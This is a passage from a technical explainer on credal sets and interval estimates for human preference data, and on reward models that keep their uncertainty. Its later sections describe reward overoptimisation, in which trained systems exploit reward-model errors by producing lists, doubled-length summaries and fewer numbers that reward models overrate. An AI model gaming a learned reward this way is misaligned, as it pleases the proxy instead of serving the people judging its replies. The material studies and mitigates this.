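In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability $p$ corresponds to a lead of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. After ten answers, A's lead over B is between 0.34 and 1.10, a range that contains the single estimate of 0.85. After a hundred, the lead is between 0.78 and 0.88.

The width of the interval is $s/(n+s)$, so $s$ is the number of answers it takes to halve the initial width. Walley suggested a value of 1 or 2. With $s = 1$, the interval from the ten answers is 0.64 to 0.73, entirely above the 60% threshold that the developer promised to apply. With $s = 2$, it extends below the threshold. The ten answers don't determine which $s$ is right, so some of the difficulty of choosing a prior remains.

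One advantage of Walley's interval for A over an estimate from a single prior is that it doesn't depend on how the analyst divides up the other answers. If she started with a uniform prior and then decided to count "equally good" separately from "B", her estimate for A would fall from 67% to 62%, although no answers had changed.

The model also assumes that every answer correctly records the person's preference. If each answer has even a 1% chance of being wrong, the interval for the share of people who really prefer A stays at 0 to 1, however many people answer. This happens because the set includes priors that put almost all their weight on everyone preferring A. A single answer for B would rule out that possibility if answers were always correct. When errors are possible, three answers for B would be improbable but not impossible if everyone preferred A, and an extreme enough prior outweighs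 them. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues published a general version of this result in 2009. An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving out the most extreme priors, but must then decide which ones to exclude.

### Missing answers

Walley's extra answers are imaginary, but surveys are often missing real answers. The economist Charles Manski has argued since around 1990 that researchers should first work out what the data imply without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply. Suppose the analyst asked twenty people, ten replied, and seven of those chose A. The share for A among all twenty is then between 7/20 (0.35), if everyone who didn't reply would have chosen B, and 17/20 (0.85), if they would all have chosen A. The earlier range for undecided voters was calculated the same way.

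In general, if a fraction $r$ of people reply and a fraction $p$ of the replies are for A, then

$$rp \;\le\; \text{share for A} \;\le\; rp + (1-r).$$

The width of Manski's bounds is $1-r$, the fraction of people who didn't reply, whatever the sample size. If 1,000 of 2,000 people reply and 700 of them choose A, the bounds are still 0.35 and 0.85. Walley's interval for the same 1,000 replies narrows to less than a quarter of a percentage point, because his $s$ stays at 2 while the number of missing answers grows in proportion to the sample. The narrow interval is accurate for people who reply to surveys, but it applies to everyone else only if their preferences are similar.

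The analyst needs either a different kind of data or an assumption to narrow Manski's bounds. If a reminder brings in five of the ten missing replies, the width falls from 50 points to 25. If she assumes that the rate among the silent ten is within 20 points of the rate among those who replied, the bounds become 0.60 and 0.80. That assumption may be reasonable, but she can't confirm it from the replies she has.

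The bounds describe only the twenty people she asked. If those people are a sample from a larger population, she can add Walley's two imaginary answers to the ten missing ones, which gives bounds of 7/22 and 19/22, or 0.32 and 0.86.

Answers go missing from preference data in less obvious ways too. Raters skip pairs that they find hard, and developers discard ties and weak preferences, as in the memory study. If the people whose answers are missing tend to have different preferences from the rest, a larger dataset will give a more precise estimate with the same error.

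### Relative likelihood

Another method keeps every rate that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one does. The likelihood of a rate is the probability it gives to the observed answers, and its relative likelihood is that probability divided by the highest one any rate gives. For seven choices out of ten, the likelihood is highest at a rate of 70%. A rate of 50% makes the same result 44% as probable, so its relative likelihood is 0.44. The analyst picks a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and keeps every rate whose relative likelihood is at least $\alpha$.

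The ten answers give a set from 0.63 to 0.76 with $\alpha = 0.9$, and from 0.40 to 0.91 with $\alpha = 0.15$. The method needs a threshold but no prior, and a strict threshold can exclude the truth. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ten tosses of a fair coin, six of which land heads. The true rate of 50% has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so the set excludes it at a threshold of 0.9 but includes it at 0.8.

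The same definition applies to any model with a likelihood, including a neural network, but nobody can list all the networks that fit a dataset nearly as well as the best one. Löhr and colleagues approximate them with an ensemble of 20 networks. They train one network as well as they can to serve as the benchmark, then stop training each of the others at a different relative likelihood between $\alpha$ and 1. At the start of training, they bias each network heavily towards one of the possible answers, so that together the networks initially cover every distribution, and the set shrinks as they learn.

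Ordinary ensembles, like those behind the entropy calculation, give sets with less computation. The two models that gave A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 produce a set from 0.5 to 0.9, without assigning weights to the models. But trained networks tend to cluster around the best fit, so the set may be much narrower than the range of models that the data allow. It contains the true probability only if the differences between training runs reflect the uncertainty that the data leave, and nothing in the training ensures that.

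When there are more than two possible answers, the developer also has to decide which distributions to include in the set besides the predictions themselves. Suppose one network gives A, a tie and B probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives 20%, 60% and 20%. She can include only the weighted averages of the two predictions, or every distribution in which each answer's probability is between the lowest and highest prediction for it. The second set is larger and contains, for example, 50%, 30% and 20%, which is not a weighted average of the two predictions. Löhr and colleagues use the larger kind because it simplifies later calculations, and acknowledge that it makes their sets wider than necessary.

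### Sets of scores and rankings

Intervals for different pairs can be combined to predict comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose seven people in ten prefer A to B, and seven in ten prefer B to C. With $s = 2$, each lead is between 0.34 and 1.10. Leads add under the Bradley–Terry model, so A leads C by between 0.67 and 2.20, and the probability that someone prefers A to C is between 0.66 and 0.90.

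The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several options. It supposes that a person picks the best option from the whole list, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, then picks the next best from those that remain, and so on. For three options,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}+e^{\theta_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{\theta_B}}{e^{\theta_B}+e^{\theta_C}}.$$

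With the leads above, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is between 0.26 and 0.52. In 2020, Destercke and colleagues published an imprecise Plackett–Luce model that uses relative likelihood to build its set of scores. Such a model can leave two options unranked when some scores in the set favour one and some favour the other.

All of this assumes that one scale of scores fits the answers. Suppose the analyst also compares A with C directly, and seven people in ten prefer C. This comparison puts A between 0.34 and 1.10 behind C, but the other two together put A at least 0.67 ahead. No scores satisfy all three intervals, so the set is empty and the analyst learns that something is wrong.

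A set built by relative likelihood gives no such warning, because it always contains the best-fitting scores, even if they fit badly. Here the best fit gives all three options equal scores, which predicts an even split for every pair, but every pair split seven to three. Relative likelihood compares each model only with the best one in its family, so it can't be used to tell whether the whole family is wrong.

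### Conformal credal sets

Conformal prediction guarantees how often a set will contain the truth even when the model is wrong, which the methods above do not. It measures a model's error on other items and allows for the same error on new ones. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses it to produce credal sets. For preference data, the procedure would be as follows.

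1. Collect some pairs of replies that many people have judged, and record the share who chose each reply.
2. Train a model to predict these shares. The training data can be ordinary single votes on other pairs.
3. Use the model to predict the shares for pairs it hasn't seen, called calibration pairs, and measure how far off each prediction is. With two options, the distance can simply be the difference between the predicted and recorded share for A.
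4. Sort the distances and find a threshold that covers the required proportion of them. For 80% coverage with 500 calibration pairs, it is the 401st smallest distance.
5. For a new pair, keep every share within that distance of the model's prediction.

If the threshold is 15 points and the model predicts that 70% of people will prefer A, the set runs from 55% to 85%. The guarantee requires the calibration pairs and the new pair to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new pair's distance is then equally likely to fall at any rank among the 501, so the chance that it is among the 401 smallest is at least 80%. This holds whatever the quality of the model, but a bad model produces large distances and therefore wide sets.

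Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier tested the method on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are judgements about language, not preferences, but they suit the test because 100 people labelled each of the 3,113 items. The dataset's creators chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the items are ambiguous. The researchers used 500 items for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training, and repeated this with ten random splits. Average coverage met or exceeded each target (80%, 90% and 95%) for all five distance measures they tried.

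The sets were often large, measured by the share of all possible distributions they contain. For three example items at 80% coverage, sets based on the simplest distance contained 24%, 33% and 31% of all distributions. This method allows the same distance around every prediction. Another method trains the model to predict a second-order distribution, so the set can be small where the model is confident. For the same three items, its sets contained 6%, 47% and 8%.

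The guarantee has three limits that matter for preferences. It holds on average over pairs, so a method could cover every easy pair and miss most of the hard ones. It may not hold if new pairs differ systematically from the calibration pairs, for example because the site has changed the order in which replies appear. And it applies to the recorded shares, which only approximate the shares in the population when few people judged each pair.

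Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% for every pair, but each calibration pair has only one vote. The recorded share is then 100% or 0%, which is 30 or 70 points from the prediction. About 30% of the distances will be 70 points, so the threshold must be 70 points to cover 80% of the pairs, and every set will run from 0% to 100%. The same happened in a simulation by Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier. With one label per item, the simplest method's set for an example item contained every possible distribution, and with a hundred labels it contained 6% of them.

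A developer who has only one vote per pair therefore needs to collect repeated votes for the calibration pairs. Even so, 500 pairs with 100 judges each would take 50,000 judgements. Using fewer judges per pair would reduce that number but widen the sets. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier prove that the guarantee can extend to the true shares if the analyst knows a bound on the error in the recorded shares and widens the sets to match. They leave open how to choose that bound in general.

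Some conformal sets also include a distribution in which everyone agrees, even for a pair on which the calibration data show that people are deeply divided. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, give each possible answer a score and keep every distribution whose average score is high enough. They prove that the resulting set is closed and convex, as a credal set should be. But the average is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring answer, so the set must contain that distribution unless it is empty. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier saw this with a similar measure, which also sometimes produced empty sets.

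### From a credal set to a set of answers

An analyst may want to predict the next person's answer rather than estimate the share of people who give each answer. A follow-up paper, *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025), derives the smallest set of answers that reaches a target probability under every distribution in a credal set. In its example, the probability of answer A is between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. Since the probability of C never exceeds 0.1, a prediction of "A or B" is right at least 90% of the time, whichever distribution is true. A single distribution from the set would not justify that guarantee, because the true distribution might be a different one.

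The method may include an answer at random to keep the prediction set no larger than necessary. For a pair whose credal set runs from 55% to 85% for A, it always includes A and includes B 78% of the time, because 0.55 + 0.78 × 0.45 is 0.90. With only two options, the predictions are not very informative, since most will list both.

The guarantee depends on the credal set containing the truth, and the researchers tested what happens when this hasn't been checked. They built credal sets from an ensemble of neural networks and used them to produce sets of answers meant to contain a random annotator's label at least 90% of the time for each item. On ChaosNLI, only 61% of items met the target, although the average over all items was 89%, which on its own would have suggested that the method worked.

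They then used conformal calibration to adjust the method so that at least 90% of items would meet the target. After calibration with full label distributions, 91% did, and the average set grew from 2.00 to 2.40 of the three possible labels. Calibration with a single label per item did almost as well on ChaosNLI, at 90%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of mostly easy-to-identify photographs, single-label calibration left the figure at 52%. Single votes may therefore be enough for some preference datasets, but a developer would need repeated votes on at least some pairs to find out.

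### Testing coverage and width

A set that contains every distribution always covers the truth but gives no information, so coverage has to be judged together with width. Löhr and colleagues measure efficiency as one minus the average width of the set's intervals across all possible answers. They call one method better than another if it does at least as well on both coverage and efficiency and better on at least one. Many pairs of methods can't be ranked this way, because one has better coverage and the other is more efficient.

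When the data are a simple count, an analyst can test a method by assuming a true rate and calculating how often the set would contain it. The table gives this frequency for the constructions that use only the counts, assuming each person independently picks A with probability 70%.

| Method | Set after 7 of 10 | Set after 70 of 100 | Coverage with 10 answers | Coverage with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
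| Walley's model, $s = 2$ | 0.58–0.75 | 0.69–0.71 | 50% | 17% |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.63–0.76 | 0.68–0.72 | 27% | 41% |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 0.15$ | 0.40–0.91 | 0.61–0.78 | 92% | 95% |
| Exact 95% confidence interval | 0.35–0.93 | 0.60–0.79 | 99% | 96% |

Coverage of Walley's interval gets worse as answers accumulate. With a hundred times as many answers, the interval is roughly a hundred times narrower, but the random error in the observed share is only ten times smaller. The interval shows how much the choice of prior affects the prediction for the next person, and an analyst shouldn't present it as a range that probably contains the true rate. She can get such a range by calculating a 95% Bayesian interval for the rate under each prior in the same set, then taking everything from the lowest end to the highest. With $s = 1$, this gives exactly the confidence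 interval in the last row.

With real people, nobody knows the true rate, so researchers use items that many people have labelled and treat the share of people who chose each label as the truth. Löhr and colleagues used ChaosNLI to compare five ways of producing credal sets from neural networks. Ordinary ensembles produced small sets with low coverage at every setting, while relative likelihood could reach high coverage with larger sets. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) describes a later method that did about as well as each of these in its own range of coverage and allowed almost any balance between high coverage and small sets. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off with *probly*, a software package and benchmark, on images that had each been labelled by about 50 people.

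Recorded shares only approximate the true rates. Suppose the true rate is 70% and a set runs from 65% to 75%. If 100 people judge the pair, the recorded share will fall outside the set about 23% of the time, and the test will count the set as a failure even though it contains the true rate. This error is more common for narrow sets, so a comparison based on few judges will tend to favour wide ones.

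A good result also doesn't show what kind of people gave the answers, since a set from 65% to 75% would pass the test in populations (a), (b) and (c). Hofman and colleagues state that they treat the annotation process as part of what generates the data and don't consider the annotators' own uncertainty.

When each pair has a single vote, an analyst can group pairs that received similar predictions. Among pairs with a set from 58% to 75%, people should choose A between 58% and 75% of the time. This test is weaker because a group can pass even when none of its sets contains the true rate for its pair. For example, if the true rate is 40% for half of these pairs and 90% for the other half, the average is 65% and the group passes.

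Some researchers instead test how useful the sets are for another task, such as recognising unfamiliar inputs. Löhr and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and checked whether the credal sets showed more epistemic uncertainty for photographs of house numbers than for images like those in the training set. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the strictest threshold scored 0.948 and the loosest 0.582. Loose thresholds tend to give better coverage, so the best setting for coverage can be among the worst for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues, whose benchmark includes several such tasks, warn that the ranking of methods may change considerably from one dataset to another. An analyst should choose a test that matches how she will use the set.

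### Scoring cautious answers

When a method names several answers instead of giving probabilities, the usual measure is discounted accuracy. It gives one point for naming the right answer alone, half a point for naming two answers that include the right one, a third of a point for three, and nothing if the right answer is missing. Naming both A and B therefore always earns 0.5, the same as tossing a coin earns on average.

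In 2012 Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá argued that this undervalues caution, because someone who dislikes risk would rather have half a point for certain than an even chance of a whole one. They proposed a utility-discounted accuracy that gives a cautious answer more credit. The two common versions give 0.65 and 0.80 for a pair of answers that includes the correct one.

The choice of version can change which method scores higher. If 70% of people pick A, a method that always answers "A" scores 0.70 on average, while a method that always answers "A or B" scores 0.65 under one version and 0.80 under the other. Before seeing the results, the analyst therefore needs to decide how much to reward caution, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

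The measure also can't show whether a cautious answer came from ignorance. A forecaster who knows for certain that the rate is 70% has no epistemic uncertainty, but she still does best under the 0.80 version by always naming both options. A high score shows that a method is cautious at the right times for that reward, and a method that uses a single well-estimated probability can also score high.

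### Scoring sets of probabilities

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting a single probability honestly, because she expects the best score only when she reports what she believes. One example is the squared-error penalty, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the person picks A, 0 if not). A forecaster who believes that the chance of A is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.22 if she reports 80%.

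Scoring an interval by averaging the penalties at its two ends encourages a forecaster to hide her uncertainty. For Walley's interval of 0.58 to 0.75, the penalty is 0.118 if the next person picks A and 0.451 if they pick B. Reporting only the midpoint, 0.67, lowers the penalty to 0.111 for A and 0.444 for B.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule can fully fix this. A score that gives each report a single real number for each outcome cannot be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. The rough reason, for scores that change smoothly with the report, is that an interval has two ends that can vary separately. A score gives each report one penalty if A happens and another if B happens. The reports worth making are those that no other report beats under both outcomes, and their pairs of penalties lie along a curve. A position on a curve takes only one number to specify,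 so the score must either give two different intervals the same penalties or make some intervals bad reports for every forecaster.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, lists this among several impossibility results. Sets can still be useful despite these results, but an analyst can't rank methods by a single all-purpose score, as she can with single probabilities. She needs to add information about how she will use the forecast.

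In 2024, Fröhlich and Williamson defined proper scores and calibration for sets relative to a decision and to a model of how the data might vary, such as a population made up of several groups. Good scores and good calibration go together for a single probability, but the two researchers found that a set can have one without the other. The simplest example is the interval from 0 to 1, which is always calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide. An analyst who evaluates sets should therefore check both and state which decision the score assumes.

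Singh and colleagues still aim to reward honesty, but they add chance to the scoring. The person who will use the forecast first announces how she would reduce a set to a single probability, for example by taking the average or the most pessimistic value, so the forecaster can work out what score to expect from each report. With one fixed rule, the forecaster still has no reason to report the whole set. If the user always takes the midpoint, an interval from 0.58 to 0.75 gets the same score as one from 0.50 to 0.83. But if the user draws the rule at random after receiving the report, sometimes taking the lower end and sometimes the upper, the forecaster has to get both ends right. This avoids the impossibility result because the score for a given report and outcome is no longer a single fixed number.

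The scheme assumes that the forecaster accepts the user's rule for reducing the set, though she may have reported a set because she had no such rule. It suits people or companies who are paid for their forecasts and might distort them to earn more. Misreporting is not a concern with a formula such as Walley's, so an analyst comparing formulas can apply the same penalties with the reduction rule she will actually use, and also measure coverage and width on pairs that many people have judged.

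## Training a model of preferences that keeps its uncertainty

Most of the sets computed so far describe pairs of replies that people have judged. A developer also has to predict what people would think of replies nobody has judged, including ones her AI system hasn't written yet. She uses a reward model for this, but an ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, with no indication of how much evidence supports that score.

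### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The developer usually starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. She removes the layer that outputs the next word and adds one that outputs a number, the score $r$. Each comparison consists of a request $x$, the preferred reply $y^+$ and the rejected reply $y^-$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right),$$

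which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded choice. The penalty is 0.36 when the preferred reply leads by 0.85, the lead estimated from the ten answers, and 1.20 when it trails by as much.

The trained network returns a score for any text. A score of 2 for a reply much like thousands of judged ones looks the same as a score of 2 for a reply in a style that no judge saw. The second score is a guess, and other networks that fit the comparisons equally well may give that reply a different score.

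Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when only their random seeds change. They trained five language models from scratch, each with a different seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models for each task and size. On comparisons like those in the training data, the 25 summary-judging models of the largest size were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The same happened with chat replies.

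### How optimisation exploits the errors

A developer can use the scores to improve a system in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the system writes $n$ replies and she keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, she adjusts the system to write high-scoring replies more often. Both methods favor high-scoring replies, and a reply can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

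Suppose 16 replies are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring reply's score will be about 1.8 too high on average. With 12,500 replies, it will be about 3.9 too high. That reply is no better than the others, although its score makes it look much better.

Real quality can also fall. In the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, people slightly preferred the longer of two summaries. A reward model can learn from this that longer is better, and the search then moves to summaries far longer than any that people judged, which they might dislike. Researchers call this overoptimisation, where the learned score keeps rising while the true quality rises for a time and then drops.

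The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the system's replies have moved from those it gave before training. The penalty limits the damage, but it applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so a large penalty also prevents improvement.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different errors, their disagreement should reveal replies whose scores are unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. The invented scores below show how the three methods differ when $\lambda = 0.5$.

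| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unusual | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

One mistaken model is enough to make the unusual reply win under the mean. The other two rules choose the ordinary reply.

To measure true quality cheaply, Coste and colleagues used a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023, in which a much larger reward model, called the gold model, takes the place of people. It labels the training comparisons and later scores the results. Coste and colleagues' gold model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the members of their ensembles had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The members trained on comparisons for 46,000 requests. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate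 the rate at which people disagree.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 replies, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when a quarter were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced but did not eliminate overoptimisation. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

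Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during reinforcement learning. With clean labels, training on the mean score almost tripled the variance among the members' scores, which suggests that the system was moving towards replies that some members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times with the mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty.

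Reversing labels at random is a mild kind of error because it narrows the better reply's lead but leaves it ahead. For example, reversing 25% of labels turns a true preference rate of 90% into 70%, and one of 60% into 55%. Human judges also make errors in the same direction, such as rewarding a confident tone, and random reversals don't imitate that.

### When every member makes the same mistake

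Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people, and their results are less encouraging. They compared ensembles of reward models whose members came from different starting language models with ensembles whose members shared one. For summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, best-of-$n$ sampling beat the original system 90% of the time with the first kind of ensemble, 87.3% with the second, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The ensemble figures come from averaging the members' scores, which was usually the best way to combine them or close to it. Taking the minimum score was worse overall, though it was slightly better when smaller reward models scored summaries.

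This seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, who found that the cautious rules did better, but they sampled up to 12,500 replies, while Eisenstein and colleagues sampled at most 64. Taking the minimum score probably helps more when the search is longer, because the search is then more likely to find a reply that one member badly overrates.

In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues saw the judge's score fall while the reward used for training rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different origins. The judge had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so they repeated the test with a language model that had not seen those comparisons, and found more overoptimisation.

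They then looked at what the trained systems wrote, and found habits that no ensemble had prevented:

- About 8% of the chat replies in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning the figure was about 50%, for three of the five members and for the ensemble as a whole.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the source also doubled.
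- Systems that the researchers trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them, which leaves less to get wrong.

In each case the members agreed that the change was an improvement. An ensemble's measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among its members, so it is almost zero when they all extrapolate the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation takes the system.

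Ensemble members need to differ to be useful, and training different members takes more computation. Training five language models from scratch is practical for research models but hardly for the largest ones, so several groups have tried to share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three output layers, which reduced overoptimisation compared with an ordinary one. The researchers wrote that they stopped at three because Coste and colleagues had found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gain from three members to four and little beyond that. According to the short survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison of ensembles that need less computation found that separate output layers protect less well than low-rank adaptation, which gives each member its own small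 set of adjustments throughout the shared network. That fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results, where members that shared more were less useful.

Combining scores also requires a common zero, because each member can add any constant to all its scores for a request without changing its fit. Suppose one member gives replies A and B scores of 1 and 0, while another gives them 11 and 12. The minimum for each reply comes from the first member, so the second member's ranking of B above A has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. The scores become roughly 0.5 and −0.5 for the first member and −0.5 and 0.5 for the second, so the minimum is about −0.5 for both replies.

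### Models that output a distribution of scores

A reward model can represent how much people's ratings vary by outputting a distribution of scores for each reply, as the model that detected hidden context did. Lou and colleagues built each member of their three-member ensemble, described earlier, this way. Each member outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and a weighted sum of the qualities gives the overall score. They learn from numerical ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset instead of comparisons.

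They tried two ways of training it. Maximum likelihood looks for the normal distribution that makes the recorded ratings most probable. For similar replies with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 0, that is a distribution with mean 3 and variance 3. The other method draws a random score from the network's distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating $R$. The average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + s\,\varepsilon - R)^2\big] = (\mu - R)^2 + s^2,$$

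where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal draw. A smaller $s$ always lowers this penalty, so the training pushes the spread towards zero however much the ratings vary. Lou and colleagues accordingly found that maximum likelihood represents uncertainty better, and used it wherever they needed uncertainty estimates.

The other method was better at picking the right reply, though. The table gives scores on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs of replies, for models that started from two existing reward models.

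| Version | Stronger starting model | Weaker starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Further training, single score | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Score distribution, squared distance | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Score distribution, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

Most of the gain over the weaker model came from further training on HelpSteer2, which the stronger model had already seen. The version with useful uncertainty estimates was less accurate than the same model with a single score.

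Lou and colleagues tested the estimates on numerical calculations, which language models do badly, to imitate unfamiliar input. The three members disagreed more on these than on ordinary requests, as they should. Each member's score distribution was also wider. Lou and colleagues intend this width to measure variation in human preferences, but people have little reason to differ over whether a sum is right. The extra width therefore seems to reflect ignorance, so the two measures don't cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

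The estimates still helped in practice. In one experiment, the system wrote several replies to each of 8,000 requests, and the researchers trained it on pairs of replies ranked by the reward model. When trained on all the pairs, the system did badly and could even get worse. Training on only the half of the pairs with the lowest uncertainty made it better than a system trained with a reward model chosen to match it. In reinforcement learning, a system trained without regard to uncertainty won 60.2% of comparisons against its starting point, as judged by GPT-4. Penalising replies whose uncertainty was above a threshold raised that figure. Strict thresholds helped less, because few replies met them.

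*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, places this model in the same group as the *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun and colleagues, 2025). Models in this group predict a mean and a variance for each score. To predict a choice between two replies, they average the Bradley–Terry formula over the possible scores. If one reply's mean score is 2 points higher, it has an 88% chance of being preferred when the scores have no spread, but only about 78% when each score has a variance of 2. A lead of 1.24 with no spread also gives 78%, so choices between these two replies alone can't show whether opinion varies a lot or the lead is small. Ratings make the variation easier to see, because several ratings of similar replies show their spread directly.

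### Intervals around the score

*RewardUQ* itself makes a different assumption. Each reply has one fixed score, and all the randomness lies in the choice between replies, so any uncertainty about a score is epistemic. A model then reports an estimate $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ for each reply, and the interval runs from $\underline{r} = r - \beta u$ to $\overline{r} = r + \beta u$, where the developer chooses $\beta$. The upper probability that people prefer A to B sets A at the top of its interval and B at the bottom of its own:

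$$\overline{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\overline{r}_A - \underline{r}_B)}}, \qquad \underline{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\underline{r}_A - \overline{r}_B)}}.$$

If A scores between 1.5 and 2.5 and B between 0.5 and 1.5, A's lead is between 0 and 2, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is between 50% and 88%.

These bounds can be much too wide. Suppose the intervals come from two ensemble members, one scoring A at 2.5 and B at 1.5, the other scoring A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. Their scores for each reply differ, but both give A a lead of exactly 1, or a 73% probability of being preferred. The interval method still produces a wide range because it treats the two scores separately.

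The researchers compared four ways to calculate $u$:

- Twenty small networks each read the output of one frozen language model and produce a score, and $u$ is the standard deviation of the scores.
- Eight low-rank adaptations of one language model do the same.
- A single trained network scores the reply 20 times with different parts switched off at random. Its score depends on how much more probable training has made the reply.
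- A Bayesian model puts one linear layer on top of a frozen language model and calculates how precisely the comparisons determine that layer's weights.

For the Bayesian model, let $z$ be the list of numbers with which the language model represents a reply. Then

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is now a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. Imagine that $z$ has two entries, warmth and exactness. A hundred comparisons had replies that differed by 1 in warmth, and one had replies that differed by 1 in exactness. A reply with one unit of warmth has an uncertainty of about 0.1, and a reply with one unit of exactness has about 1. Swapping $z^+$ and $z^-$ doesn't change $H$, so the uncertainty is the same whether people were unanimous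 or evenly split. It reflects only which kinds of difference the data covered. It also keeps growing as a reply moves further in a poorly covered direction, which is where ensemble members can all go wrong together. (A fuller version of the formula gives more weight to close comparisons. *RewardUQ* leaves this out to save computation.)

The researchers trained all four on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. They call a prediction confident when the two replies' intervals don't overlap. Their ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

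$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T},$$

where $T$ and $F$ count the correct and incorrect predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ count the confident ones among them. A model that gets 80 pairs out of 100 right, and is confident about 40 of those and two of its mistakes, scores 0.42. A model with the same accuracy that is confident about everything scores 0.40. One that gets 90 right and is also confident about everything scores 0.62. The ranking therefore depends heavily on accuracy, and a model that never admits doubt can do well.

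The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the 20 small networks on the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that rely on a frozen language model did much better when that model had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

The bounds were reasonably well calibrated, with errors usually below 0.04. But the measure penalises a bound only when the observed rate falls outside it, so it doesn't discourage wide intervals. The researchers chose not to test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better systems after reinforcement learning, because other choices in that training would have obscured the comparison.

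### Which of these are credal sets

The definitions from earlier sections sort the methods as follows.

| Method | What it keeps | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of an ensemble | One score per reply | Single probability |
| Mean minus variance, or minimum | One cautious score per reply | Heuristic |
| All members' predictions, with the values between them | A range of probabilities | Credal set |
| Score distribution | Spread of ratings | Distribution over scores, meant to describe variation among answers |
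| Bayesian linear layer | A distribution over weights | Second-order distribution |
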